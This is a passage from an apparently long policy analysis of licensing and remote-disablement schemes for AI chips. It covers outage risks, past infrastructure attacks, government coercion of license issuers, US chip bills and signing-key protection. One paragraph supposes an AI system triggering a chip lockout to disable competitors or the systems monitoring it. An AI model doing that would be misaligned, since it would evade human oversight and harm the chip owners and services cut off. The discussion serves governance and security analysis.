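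Spreading the expiry dates protects the fleet but not a large training job, in which thousands of chips work in step and one stopped chip holds up the rest. If *n* licenses expire at random moments over a period *T*, the first expiry comes after *T*/(*n* + 1) on average. For 10,000 chips and 30 days, that is 4.3 minutes. The operator could swap in a spare chip and resume from the last saved copy of the model, but the next chip would stop about four minutes later. By day 3, about 1,000 of the job's chips would have stopped. A better schedule would give all the chips in a cluster the same expiry date and vary the date between clusters, so that a short outage would leave most clusters unaffected.

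The embedded off-switch has the same problem inside each chip, because one block shutting off can make the chip's results wrong. If a thousand blocks used up their allowances at random times over 30 days, the first would run out after about 43 minutes. The issuer would therefore have to top up all of a chip's blocks together. Even then, the blocks would run out at different times, because each one counts the operations it permits and busy circuits use up their allowance sooner than idle ones.

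Early renewal helps much more. If each chip gets a new 30-day license halfway through the old one, every chip has between 15 and 30 days left when an outage begins, so no chip stops for the first 15 days. The table compares this with one-day licenses, again assuming that renewals are evenly spread.

| License length and renewal | First chips stop | 10% stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed on expiry | Almost at once | 3 days | 30 days |
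| 30 days, renewed at half-life | 15 days | 16.5 days | 30 days |
| 1 day, renewed on expiry | Almost at once | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 day, renewed at half-life | 12 hours | 13.2 hours | 24 hours |

Early renewal slows enforcement. When a regulator decides to stop a chip with a 30-day license, the chip runs for another 15 days on average if its owner renews on expiry, and 22.5 days if the owner renews halfway through the term. Renewing halfway through also doubles the number of licenses the issuer has to sign.

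A shared expiry date brought down the network of the British mobile operator O2 on 6 December 2018. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), the regulator Ofcom's account of its investigation, the cause was a security certificate, a signed file that software trusts only until a set date. The supplier, Ericsson, had built the certificate into software that manages phones' connections to the network, and the software failed when the certificate expired at 04:30. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that the same fault hit SoftBank's network in Japan.

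O2 could hardly have prepared for this, because Ericsson had never told it that the built-in certificate was a risk. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a working fix. If chips renewed one-day licenses halfway through, the first would stop after 12 hours without a license issuer. If the issuer were down for as long as O2 was, about nine in ten chips on that schedule would stop. With 30-day licenses renewed halfway through, none would stop, provided they all stayed powered on.

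O2 then brought its services back in stages, because restoring everything at once might have overloaded the network again. A license issuer would face a similar rush after a long outage. In Petrie's example, a million chips with a thousand blocks each would need a billion signatures to restart. The normal load, at two licenses per block per day, is about 23,000 signatures a second. An issuer with only that much capacity would take 12 hours to restart the fleet, and would need 12 times as much to do it in one hour.

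### A power cut during an issuer outage

When a chip with an embedded off-switch loses power, its allowance restarts at zero, even if it was renewed early. A chip that had 29 days left before a power cut has none afterward, and if the issuer is down at the time, the chip stays off until the issuer recovers.

The two failures may well happen together. An earthquake or regional blackout could hit both the issuer and some of the data centers it serves, and an attacker could time one failure to follow the other. Batteries and generators protect many data centers from short grid failures, but operators also restart chips to install updates or clear faults. If each chip restarted at random about once a month, an issuer outage would stop 10 percent of the fleet within about three days and 39 percent within 15 days, before any license expired. If the chips renewed only on expiry, about 19 percent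 would stop within three days. Early renewal would therefore halve the early losses but no longer prevent them.

Petrie's firmware design is more resilient because it stores licenses. Five unused licenses of 10^15 cycles each provide about 29 days of running time at two billion cycles a second. But each restart wastes whatever is left of the license in use, so five restarts would bring the chip to its last license, and a sixth would leave it with none. Petrie writes that to keep a partly used allowance through a power cut, the chip would need memory that only it can rewrite. Otherwise an owner could save a copy of a full allowance and restore it whenever it ran low. His variant for chips without suitable memory requests a new license at each boot, so it would fail in the same way as the embedded design.

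Owners of Google's Chromecast, a device that plays internet video on a television, had a similar experience in March 2025. Second-generation models stopped working, apparently because a ten-year certificate expired on 9 March (Bitdefender, *Chromecast chaos*, 2025). A factory reset, many people's first response to a broken device, made matters worse. Google (2025) told owners not to try it, began sending out a fix on 13 March and said on 17 March that the fault was fixed. Anyone who had already reset a device also needed a new version of the setup app, which didn't reach all users until 20 March.

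Data-center staff might make the same mistake, since restarting a cluster is an obvious thing to try when a few of its chips halt. With embedded off-switches, a restart would erase the allowance of every chip still working.

### Attacks and accidents on a similar scale

Nobody has yet locked out a fleet of AI chips, but attackers have disabled large numbers of other devices through the systems that manage them. The best-documented case began on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intruders got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that they used legitimate management commands to overwrite data in many customers' modems simultaneously. Modems had been dropping off the network gradually, then large numbers across Europe dropped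 off within about 45 minutes.

The 2022 Viasat hack is close to what would happen if someone captured an "off" command. The network could already send instructions to all of its modems, so the intruders did not need to break into each one. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that 40,000 to 45,000 modems were disabled, and that the intruders reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to spread destructive code. Viasat had written about five weeks after the attack that it had found no evidence that they used the normal update process. If the later report is right, the attack was nearer to malicious firmware than to an "off" command, although the modems stopped just as suddenly either way. Roughly 12 hours passed between the first login attempts and the mass disconnection.

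Viasat found the modems physically undamaged and said that a factory reset would fully restore them. But by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors, because that was often the quickest way to get customers back online. Thousands of the modems never resumed operation. The attackers also flooded Viasat's systems with requests, which kept repaired modems from reconnecting. Attackers could do the same to a license issuer while all its chips were requesting licenses to restart.

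Hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers at an American internet provider failed during a 72-hour period in October 2023, and all of them had to be replaced. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, described the incident in *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024). The researchers never recovered the destructive code, but they are confident that someone deliberately sent out malicious firmware. They don't know how the attacker got in.

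News reports, including one from The Hacker News (2024), put the toll at more than 600,000 routers, which may be too high. Black Lotus Labs later revised its account to say that the attack mainly hit one brand, ActionTec, and that the provider may have taken other models offline to limit the damage. Internet scans had shown about 179,000 addresses with ActionTec devices disappearing. The true number is probably between the two figures.

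An accident caused a far larger outage on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent computers running its software a faulty configuration file that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking tool let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate from the insurance services company Parametrix that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

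| Outage | Cause | Scale | How fast | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2, 2018 | Expired certificate | 25 million direct customers | At the moment of expiry | Almost 23 hours |
| Viasat, 2022 | Attack through the management network | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | Many within 45 minutes | Network fully stable within days; modem replacement continued for at least five weeks |
| US routers, 2023 | Attack, probably with malicious firmware | About 179,000 to 600,000 routers | 72 hours | Replacement of the disabled routers; total time not published |
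| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | More than 97% after 5 days, about 99% after 10 |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Apparently an expired certificate | Not published | At or soon after expiry | 8 days; 11 for devices that owners had reset |

Three of these five outages involved no attacker. Licensing schemes could suffer similar accidents, and Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use. Such a flaw would be present in every chip with the same design, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture.

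Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its bad file were unaffected, because they never received it. The company has since promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group. Staged releases would also protect chips against bad firmware, but not against a license outage, because chips with a dead man's switch stop when they receive no new license.

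In other ways data centers should recover more easily. CrowdStrike fixed its file within 78 minutes, but crashed computers often needed manual repair, and Viasat had to get new modems to homes across Europe through local distributors. AI chips are in far fewer buildings, with staff on site, and a halted chip in Petrie's firmware design still accepts a valid license. Recovery from an ordinary lockout might therefore take little longer than repairing the issuer. Bricking would be much worse than it was for the routers, because AI accelerators cost much more to replace and no one keeps a spare fleet.

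### Which services depend on these chips

The harm from a lockout would depend on what the chips were being used for. Nvidia, which opposes any remote way of disabling its products, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its graphics processors (GPUs) are used in CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers, casino machines and game consoles.

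Nvidia doesn't say which of its chips this equipment contains, and the licensing proposals would cover only some of them. The CNAS proposal is for data-center AI chips, and Petrie uses the H100 as his example. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators focus on chips designed for AI supercomputers and exclude consumer hardware as far as possible. A scanner or a car needs a processor that can work inside it, so most of Nvidia's examples probably use smaller chips that would never need a license. Only the supercomputers clearly fall within the proposals. Licensing every Nvidia GPU would create the danger that the company describes, but none of these proposals would do that.

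Indirect dependence is harder to rule out. A hospital may own no data-center accelerators and still send its scans to a cloud service that runs on them. A bank's fraud checks or an emergency call center's translation software could depend on them in the same way. There appears to be no public inventory of critical services that rely on such chips. An issuer would know who owned each chip but not who the owner's customers were.

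The attack on Viasat disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and the company's security chief said afterwards that Viasat hadn't known a large wind farm depended on its service. Computing's report on O2 also lists London's public transport timetables and some hospital trusts among the services affected. Without an inventory of which services depend on which chips, an issuer couldn't tell which chips to restart first.

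Older chips would limit the damage from a lockout for some years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that AI chips already in circulation, including ones that cannot report on themselves, will keep working for a long transition period even if new chips have to include controls. During a lockout, operators could move their most important work onto those chips if they had kept enough of them and the work could run on older hardware. This protection would shrink as owners retired the old chips.

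Nvidia argues more broadly that any built-in "kill switch" is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Part of Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to the licensing proposals, because it is aimed at controls that work without the owner's knowledge or consent. The owner of a licensed chip would know about the license and would probably have to request it. The Clipper Chip is also a better warning about stolen keys than about lockout, because the danger was that outsiders might read messages, not that telephones would stop working.

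But openness does not remove a single point of failure. Ma and Forzani, researchers who do not sell chips, agree with Nvidia that switches that shut down a whole chip create one, and they also warn of collateral damage. They propose slowing chips down instead, which would make a lockout less harmful, but the mechanism would still be a single point of failure if an attacker could trigger the slowdown across a fleet.

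Nvidia seems to be more flexible about tracking. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could build the location tracking the bill calls for. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its two positions are compatible, because a chip that only reports its location can't be locked out by a missing report. In November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill.

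Sastry and colleagues see possible uses for remote enforcement but warn that it could be turned against the public. Criminals, or AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended, might use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down or manipulate computing infrastructure. This could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger human life. Sastry and colleagues cite *Who Controls the off Switch?*, a 2010 paper in which Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria raised the same worry about electricity meters that a utility can disconnect remotely.

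The warning about AI systems is more speculative than the one about criminals. An AI system that ran on licensed chips would normally have more use for forged licenses than for a lockout, since a lockout could stop it too. It would gain from a lockout mainly if it wanted to disable competitors or the systems that monitored it, and could keep running because it had its own supply of licenses or ran on older chips.

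Because of these dangers, Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases, such as those where fast action is especially valuable. But fast action requires short licenses. If licenses are short enough for a regulator to stop any chip within a day, an issuer outage of a day will stop every chip.

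## When a government controls or coerces the issuer

A government that controls the issuer can lock out chips without stealing a key or attacking a server, because it can decide who gets licenses. A license that the issuer signs under pressure still has a valid signature, and chips shut down by design when the issuer refuses to sign. An owner who suspects abuse will therefore find nothing wrong with the cryptography.

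A government could also order the issuer to license a military project that an international agreement forbids. The issuer would have authorized these licenses, so they would be genuine, and an inspector who compared the issuer's records with the chips in use would find that they matched. A hardware security module would not prevent this, because it signs whatever authorized staff tell it to sign.

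### Four kinds of control

| Kind | How the government gets its way | What the affected owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful compulsion | A sanctions order, export rule or court order binds the issuer | A refusal, usually with a legal reason that the owner can contest |
| Covert coercion | Officials threaten the issuer or its staff, or serve a secret order | A refusal with a false reason, or what looks like a technical fault |
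| Insider capture | People loyal to the government make the issuer's decisions | A decision that looks routine, perhaps even to the issuer's other staff |
| Open use as a weapon | The government says it will withhold licenses until it gets what it wants | A public threat, possibly long before any chip stops |

Legal compulsion is probably the most likely way for a government to control the issuer, because companies obey sanctions and export rules every day. Any country where the issuer has its headquarters, signing servers or senior staff may be able to give it orders, even if that country did not set up the licensing scheme.

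Petrie distrusted manufacturers as issuers because of their commercial interest, but that interest also gives them some reason to resist a political order to cut off a customer. A regulator is already part of the government, so replacing the manufacturer with a regulator makes lax licensing less likely but makes it easier to refuse licenses for political reasons.

A government that wants to do damage without taking the blame could secretly pressure the issuer to delay a company's license renewals and call it an outage. It could also gain control of an employee at the issuer, which would be just as hard to detect. Putting a back door in firmware takes engineering skill, but an employee who manages the list of approved chips could cause a lockout just by deleting an entry.

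Open threats work best if the government never has to carry them out. Each threat also gives buyers everywhere a reason to look for chips that don't need the government's permission to run.

### Tractors, chipmaking machines and a prosecutor's email

Companies have already cut off machines and services across borders, or prepared to. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine. Some of it went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed businessman. If his account is right, the lock did what supporters of chip licensing hope for, since it made stolen equipment useless in a place no court order could reach. But a remote lock works regardless of who is in the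 right, so it would have worked equally well against a Ukrainian farmer.

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is one of its main customers. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the two companies could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this after American officials raised the danger of an invasion. The report described only this ability, not an actual shutdown. It matters here because the Dutch and American governments had begun to include a private company's off-switch in their war planning, even though neither owned the machines.

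The case closest to a coerced license issuer is also the most disputed. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but also that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while Khan lost his account, but neither makes clear who decided to disconnect him. Similarly, if a company were denied a chip license because of sanctions, the issuer, the government and perhaps a cloud provider might each say that another had made the decision.

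### China and the H20

Suspicion of a remote off-switch can cause trouble even when nobody has shown that one exists. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what happened to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks", citing claims by American experts that the chips could report their users' location or shut down remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any back door.

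The summons came only weeks after the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China. China also had its own motive, since it was already using American export controls to justify investment in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the H20 itself. It shows more clearly that discussion in Washington of possible future chip features gave a foreign regulator grounds to question existing chips, and a real licensing scheme would give it firmer grounds.

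### The argument against remote disablement

Nvidia published its statement against kill switches in August 2025, the month after the summons. Its security argument, that a remote control is a single point of failure, applies whether a thief or a government uses the control. The rest of the statement is about ownership and trust. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake, in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

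*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, which Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the political case more fully. He was responding to the CNAS proposal for operating licenses and a similar one from the research organization RAND. Castro mainly objects that both foreign and American users would fear that the US government could shut down their computing on its own authority. He explains RAND's scheme with an example in which a company in India buys 10,000 GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government then refuses further licenses, and the chips become useless. If the Indian company had kept the chips and its government had quarreled with the US government, the same refusal would have disabled them too.

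The flexHEG researchers largely accept this. They think a system that one country designs and runs might work at first, but that other countries would not accept it for long. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body set the standard and oversee production. They want rival states to review the design together and justify each choice in detail, so that nobody can easily hide a weakness. They also doubt that commercial security features would be adequate, because chip companies rush products to market and buyers struggle to judge how secure they are. This proposal answers Castro only if states build the international version, and it doesn't defend a scheme in which the US government decides alone.

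Castro also points to a double standard. The United States has objected to Chinese connected cars and port cranes because China might disable them remotely, so it could hardly expect other countries to welcome American chips with a similar feature. A supporter could reply that buyers would know about a published license, unlike a hidden channel in a crane. That answers the complaint about secrecy, but port operators would presumably still object to a crane that needed Beijing's permission to operate, even if the requirement were disclosed.

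The next premise is that customers would leave. Castro expects licensing to raise costs and make American chips less competitive while adding nothing that buyers want. CSIS draws a parallel with the American F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about US control through its software. The three countries also cited rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so the parallel can't show how much the worry about software mattered.

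CNAS's case for licensing suggests the reply that a regulator who could withdraw permission later might approve sales it would otherwise ban. Castro quotes CNAS's idea that export rules could change through "a simple software update", without new chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking chips, argues similarly for location checks, on the grounds that regulators who can't trace chips have to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. This gives a buyer in one of those regions a good reason to accept controls, but a buyer in Germany or Japan who can already get the chips would gain little and take on a new risk.

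Losing customers would also weaken the scheme. Ansari warns that chip controls depend on a few companies and countries dominating production, and that this dominance may fade in about the time it takes to develop the hardware. If fear of coercion sends buyers to other suppliers, the dominance will fade sooner.

A buyer who knows about the license before paying has consented only to the rules in force at the time, and CNAS values licensing because the rules can change. A company could buy chips for an approved purpose and find three years later that a new administration no longer approves of that purpose. FlexHEG limits this risk by requiring that parties named in advance agree to any rule change, though the chips' owner may not be one of them.

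Finally, Castro doubts that export controls hold China back much, since China has a stock of chips and is developing its own supply. If he is right, using licensing to enforce export controls would bring its political drawbacks for little benefit. This objection is much weaker against using licensing to enforce a treaty that China had signed.

### Whether manufacturers already have this power

Nvidia already signs its chips' firmware, and whoever holds a firmware-signing key can sign an update that stops chips from working. A government could order Nvidia to sign such an update today. Supporters of licensing could also reply, then, that a license adds little to a power that every buyer already accepts.

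No current buyer is fully independent of the manufacturer. An owner who declines firmware updates has to live with known security flaws. But disabling chips through firmware is much harder than withholding a license.

To sabotage chips through firmware, a government would have to get engineers to write and sign the code, and any of them might object or leak the plan. The chips' owner would also have to install the firmware, and might test it first. Afterward, the owner would have a file signed with the manufacturer's key to show to researchers and newspapers. Refusing a license needs no new code and leaves no such file, and the issuer's staff already turn down applicants as part of their job.

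A licensing scheme would therefore turn a power that is awkward to use and easy to expose into a routine one. The older power would remain, so in Petrie's firmware design, a government that controlled both the manufacturer and the regulator could choose between the two.

Nvidia now requires some customers to use monitoring software that was once optional. Its 2025 statement accepted optional software under the customer's control as a legitimate alternative to kill switches. In December of that year it introduced a service that lets data-center customers track where their GPUs are, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the company again ruled out a kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, "neoclouds" (companies that mainly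 rent out AI chips) outside the United States must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. The software reports on chips and does not stop them, but the change shows how quickly a voluntary tool can become a condition of doing business.

### What US legislation would require

Congress has so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

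The bill's supporters are now trying to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) listed three chip measures that might be included. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the measures, according to a Politico report cited in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The measures were not yet law on 4 December.

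| Measure | What it would do | Effect on chips or machines already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | None on whether a chip runs |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; target Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | No remote lock reported, though some users could lose rented computing |
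| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | No remote lock reported, but a machine without servicing may eventually stop |

The MATCH Act comes closest to denying people the use of equipment they own. Negotiators softened it from an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China to a requirement that ASML and similar companies get US permission first. This permission resembles a chip license because the government can renew or refuse it, but it works much more slowly, through access to technicians and spare parts.

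Whether the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches depends on a clause that both sides tend to simplify. The CAIS Action Fund writes that the bill explicitly forbids them. FDD Action (2026), another advocacy group that backs the bill, likewise describes the clause as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The wording is narrower in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that a Michigan congressman offered for the House defense bill in June. Nobody may read the section as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places.)

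The bill does not require disablement, and the clause would be a strong argument against an official who tried to impose it under this law. But the bill doesn't ban building or selling chips with a remote lock, so a manufacturer could add one voluntarily. A separate clause preserves the Secretary's other powers to enforce export controls, so the bill doesn't settle whether Commerce could use those powers to demand a lock.

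The rest of Huizenga's text also points toward tracking. The first requirements would take effect within a year and could use only techniques already feasible when the law passed, which would rule out the hardware licensing designs. A failed check might lead to a report to the Commerce Department, but nothing in the text would require the chip to stop working. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The 2025 version left more room for control. According to CSIS, it included a second phase in which officials would study features such as throttling and could make them mandatory within two years.

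A provision allowing the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user could still be useful to a later licensing scheme. Any issuer would need much the same list to decide who gets licenses, and a government that wanted to cut off one country's chips would need it too.

### Holding everyone's chips hostage

An international scheme would prevent a government from deciding alone, but it could also let any one government shut down every chip in the scheme. The safeguards that Aarne and Petrie consider for flexHEG include requiring consensus among approvers, so that none of them can impose new rules alone, and limiting the lifetime of updates, so that every chip has to stay current. If chips stop working when an update expires and every approver must sign the next one, a single approver can stop all of the chips by refusing to sign.

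Normally a state can't easily threaten to block license renewals by refusing to sign them, because its own chips would stop too. The threat becomes dangerous if the state has secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips. Suppose two blocs, A and B, have a million licensed chips each, and both must sign every renewal. A unlocks 100,000 of its chips and then refuses to sign. Once the current licenses expire, A has 100,000 working chips and B has none. A can then demand concessions in return for its signature, and B can't retaliate by refusing to sign, because that wouldn't affect A's unlocked chips.

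Whether A would want to do this depends on how much it cares about being ahead. Let *a* and *b* be the number of chips in each bloc and *f* the share of its own that A has unlocked. If A counts each of its working chips as a gain of 1 and each of B's as a loss of *w*, refusing pays when

*w* × *b* > (1 − *f*) × *a*

With equal fleets and nothing unlocked, *w* has to exceed 1, so A would refuse only if it cared more about B losing its chips than about keeping its own. Unlocking a tenth of its chips lowers the threshold only to 0.9, because A still gives up the other 900,000. Unlocking half lowers it to 0.5. This simple model understates the temptation if A believes that whichever bloc leads in AI will dominate the other. In that case, having even 100,000 working chips while B has none could be worth losing the rest.

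The model also helps explain why some people might welcome a mutual veto. As long as neither bloc can unlock its chips, each can stop the other's AI development, but only by also stopping its own. A state that caught its rival breaking the agreement could respond without bombing a data center, and the rival would know this beforehand. Aarne and Petrie include embracing veto power among their options. In their own model, comprehensive agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though they acknowledge that it reduces each state's choices and outcomes to simple alternatives.

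The balance is less stable when the blocs are unequal. If A has 200,000 chips and B has 800,000, A benefits from refusing once *w* exceeds 0.25, even if A has unlocked no chips. The weaker bloc could freeze AI everywhere and lose far less than its rival. This advantage might persuade the weaker bloc to join such an agreement, but it would give the stronger bloc a reason to stay out.

A mutual veto therefore needs a good way to find unlocked chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 10,000 compromised chips, the chance would be above 99.99 percent. The testers would still have to recognize that the chip was compromised. Factory tests also would not catch chips that a state altered after delivery, which is the more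 natural way to carry out the hostage plan. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as with the seals and inspections used in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would then need regular access to each bloc's data centers and would have to find the tampering before the refusal came.

Older chips that need no license would reduce A's leverage for a while. If each bloc also had 300,000 of them, A's refusal would leave A with 400,000 working chips and B with 300,000. A would still lead, but hardly by enough to dictate terms.

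Aarne and Petrie describe a related danger, that a bloc designing the guarantee processor for the other's chips could leave a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism and later use it to restrict those chips. One of their remedies is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a back door to grant itself forbidden permission, but either could lock down the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

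Countries outside both blocs would have the least protection. If the blocs fell out and one of them stopped signing, the outsiders' chips would stop working too, and those countries would have no signature of their own to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie argue that outside countries could trust the paired processors as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. That argument addresses collusion, which is fairly unlikely between rivals, but not a bloc's refusal to sign.

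## Guarding the signing key

A license issuer has to keep its signing key secret but also available, because chips stop working when nobody can sign licenses. It also has to prevent misuse of the key, since an attacker who can get an unapproved license signed doesn't need to steal the key. These aims conflict. A single copy in a sealed vault is hard to steal but easy to lose, while a key on a busy server is always available but easier for an intruder to use.

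### What a hardware security module protects

The standard way to keep a signing key secret is to create it inside a hardware security module (HSM), which signs messages and never lets the key out unencrypted. But an intruder who takes over the server connected to the module can have it sign anything while the access lasts, as Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* explains and as happened at DigiNotar.

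The intruder may keep this access long after leaving the server. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, a security blog post, points out that software often logs in to the module with a credential kept in an ordinary file. The intruder can copy the credential and use it later from any machine that can reach the module. The module cannot identify which program sent a request or why, so its records seldom contain enough detail to show misuse.

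One set of DigiNotar's keys, used for card payments, may not have been misused. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the smartcard that activated them had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder had taken over the server that managed these keys, but he couldn't have signed anything with them unless staff had left them active beforehand.

Some modules can run their owner's code, which can limit how often a key signs or set how many people must approve. A license issuer could use such code to cap the number of licenses signed each day. With one license per chip per month, a million chips need about 33,000 licenses a day. If the cap were 40,000, an intruder could forge fewer than 7,000 a day before genuine applicants were turned away. But an intruder who wanted a lockout could use up the whole cap every morning. The cap would also slow recovery from a fault that wiped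 out everyone's licenses, since replacing a million of them would take 25 days.

A limit for each chip would do less harm. The module could refuse to sign more than two different licenses a month for any one chip, but still re-sign an old license on request in case it was lost. Re-signing would be safe in Petrie's firmware design because a chip accepts each license only once.

### The DNS root key

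Organizations that run large signing systems usually keep their most powerful key, the root key, offline. They use it only to approve less powerful working keys, and they do the daily signing with those. If someone steals a working key, the organization can use the root key to approve a replacement.

The best-documented example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. Signatures let software detect forged answers. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that the root key signs a working key, which in turn signs the data. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, looks after the root key through its IANA service, and the American company Verisign holds the working key. About four times a year, a ceremony approves Verisign's keys for the next quarter:

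1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it plans to use, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
2. Staff, auditors and outside experts meet at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers", none of whom works for ICANN or Verisign, take their smartcards from safe deposit boxes and insert them into the HSM one at a time.
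4. Those present check that the file's fingerprint matches the original, and the HSM signs.
5. Staff shut the HSM down and send the signatures to Verisign.

The HSMs are never connected to a network and can erase their keys if someone tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside experts. IANA publishes extensive records after its ceremonies. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script for the 12 August ceremony, footage from three cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM.

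If Verisign's working key were stolen, it would become useless within about six months unless the root key signed it again. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) forbids any root-key signature that is valid for more than 21 days or expires more than 180 days ahead.

The crypto officers have less control than the three-of-seven rule suggests. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the officers can't attend and existing signatures are about to expire. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. Staff could therefore activate the key without the officers. Having outsiders involved mainly makes it hard for staff to do so secretly.

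IANA made another concession to availability in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people from traveling. A new rule let it sign more than 180 days ahead at a ceremony if later ceremonies might be impossible. IANA has to store the extra signatures securely and release them only as they come within the usual limit. An issuer using Petrie's firmware design could also sign licenses ahead of a foreseeable disruption, but one using his embedded off-switch could not, because that design needs fresh nonces.

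The DNS could survive the complete loss of its root key, because IANA would create and publish a new one and operators would update their software to trust it. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a planned change of root key took effect on 11 October 2026. An issuer whose public key is built into a chip's circuitry cannot replace its key this way, so it needs to protect the signing key against loss even more carefully than IANA does.

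### The software industry's hardware rule

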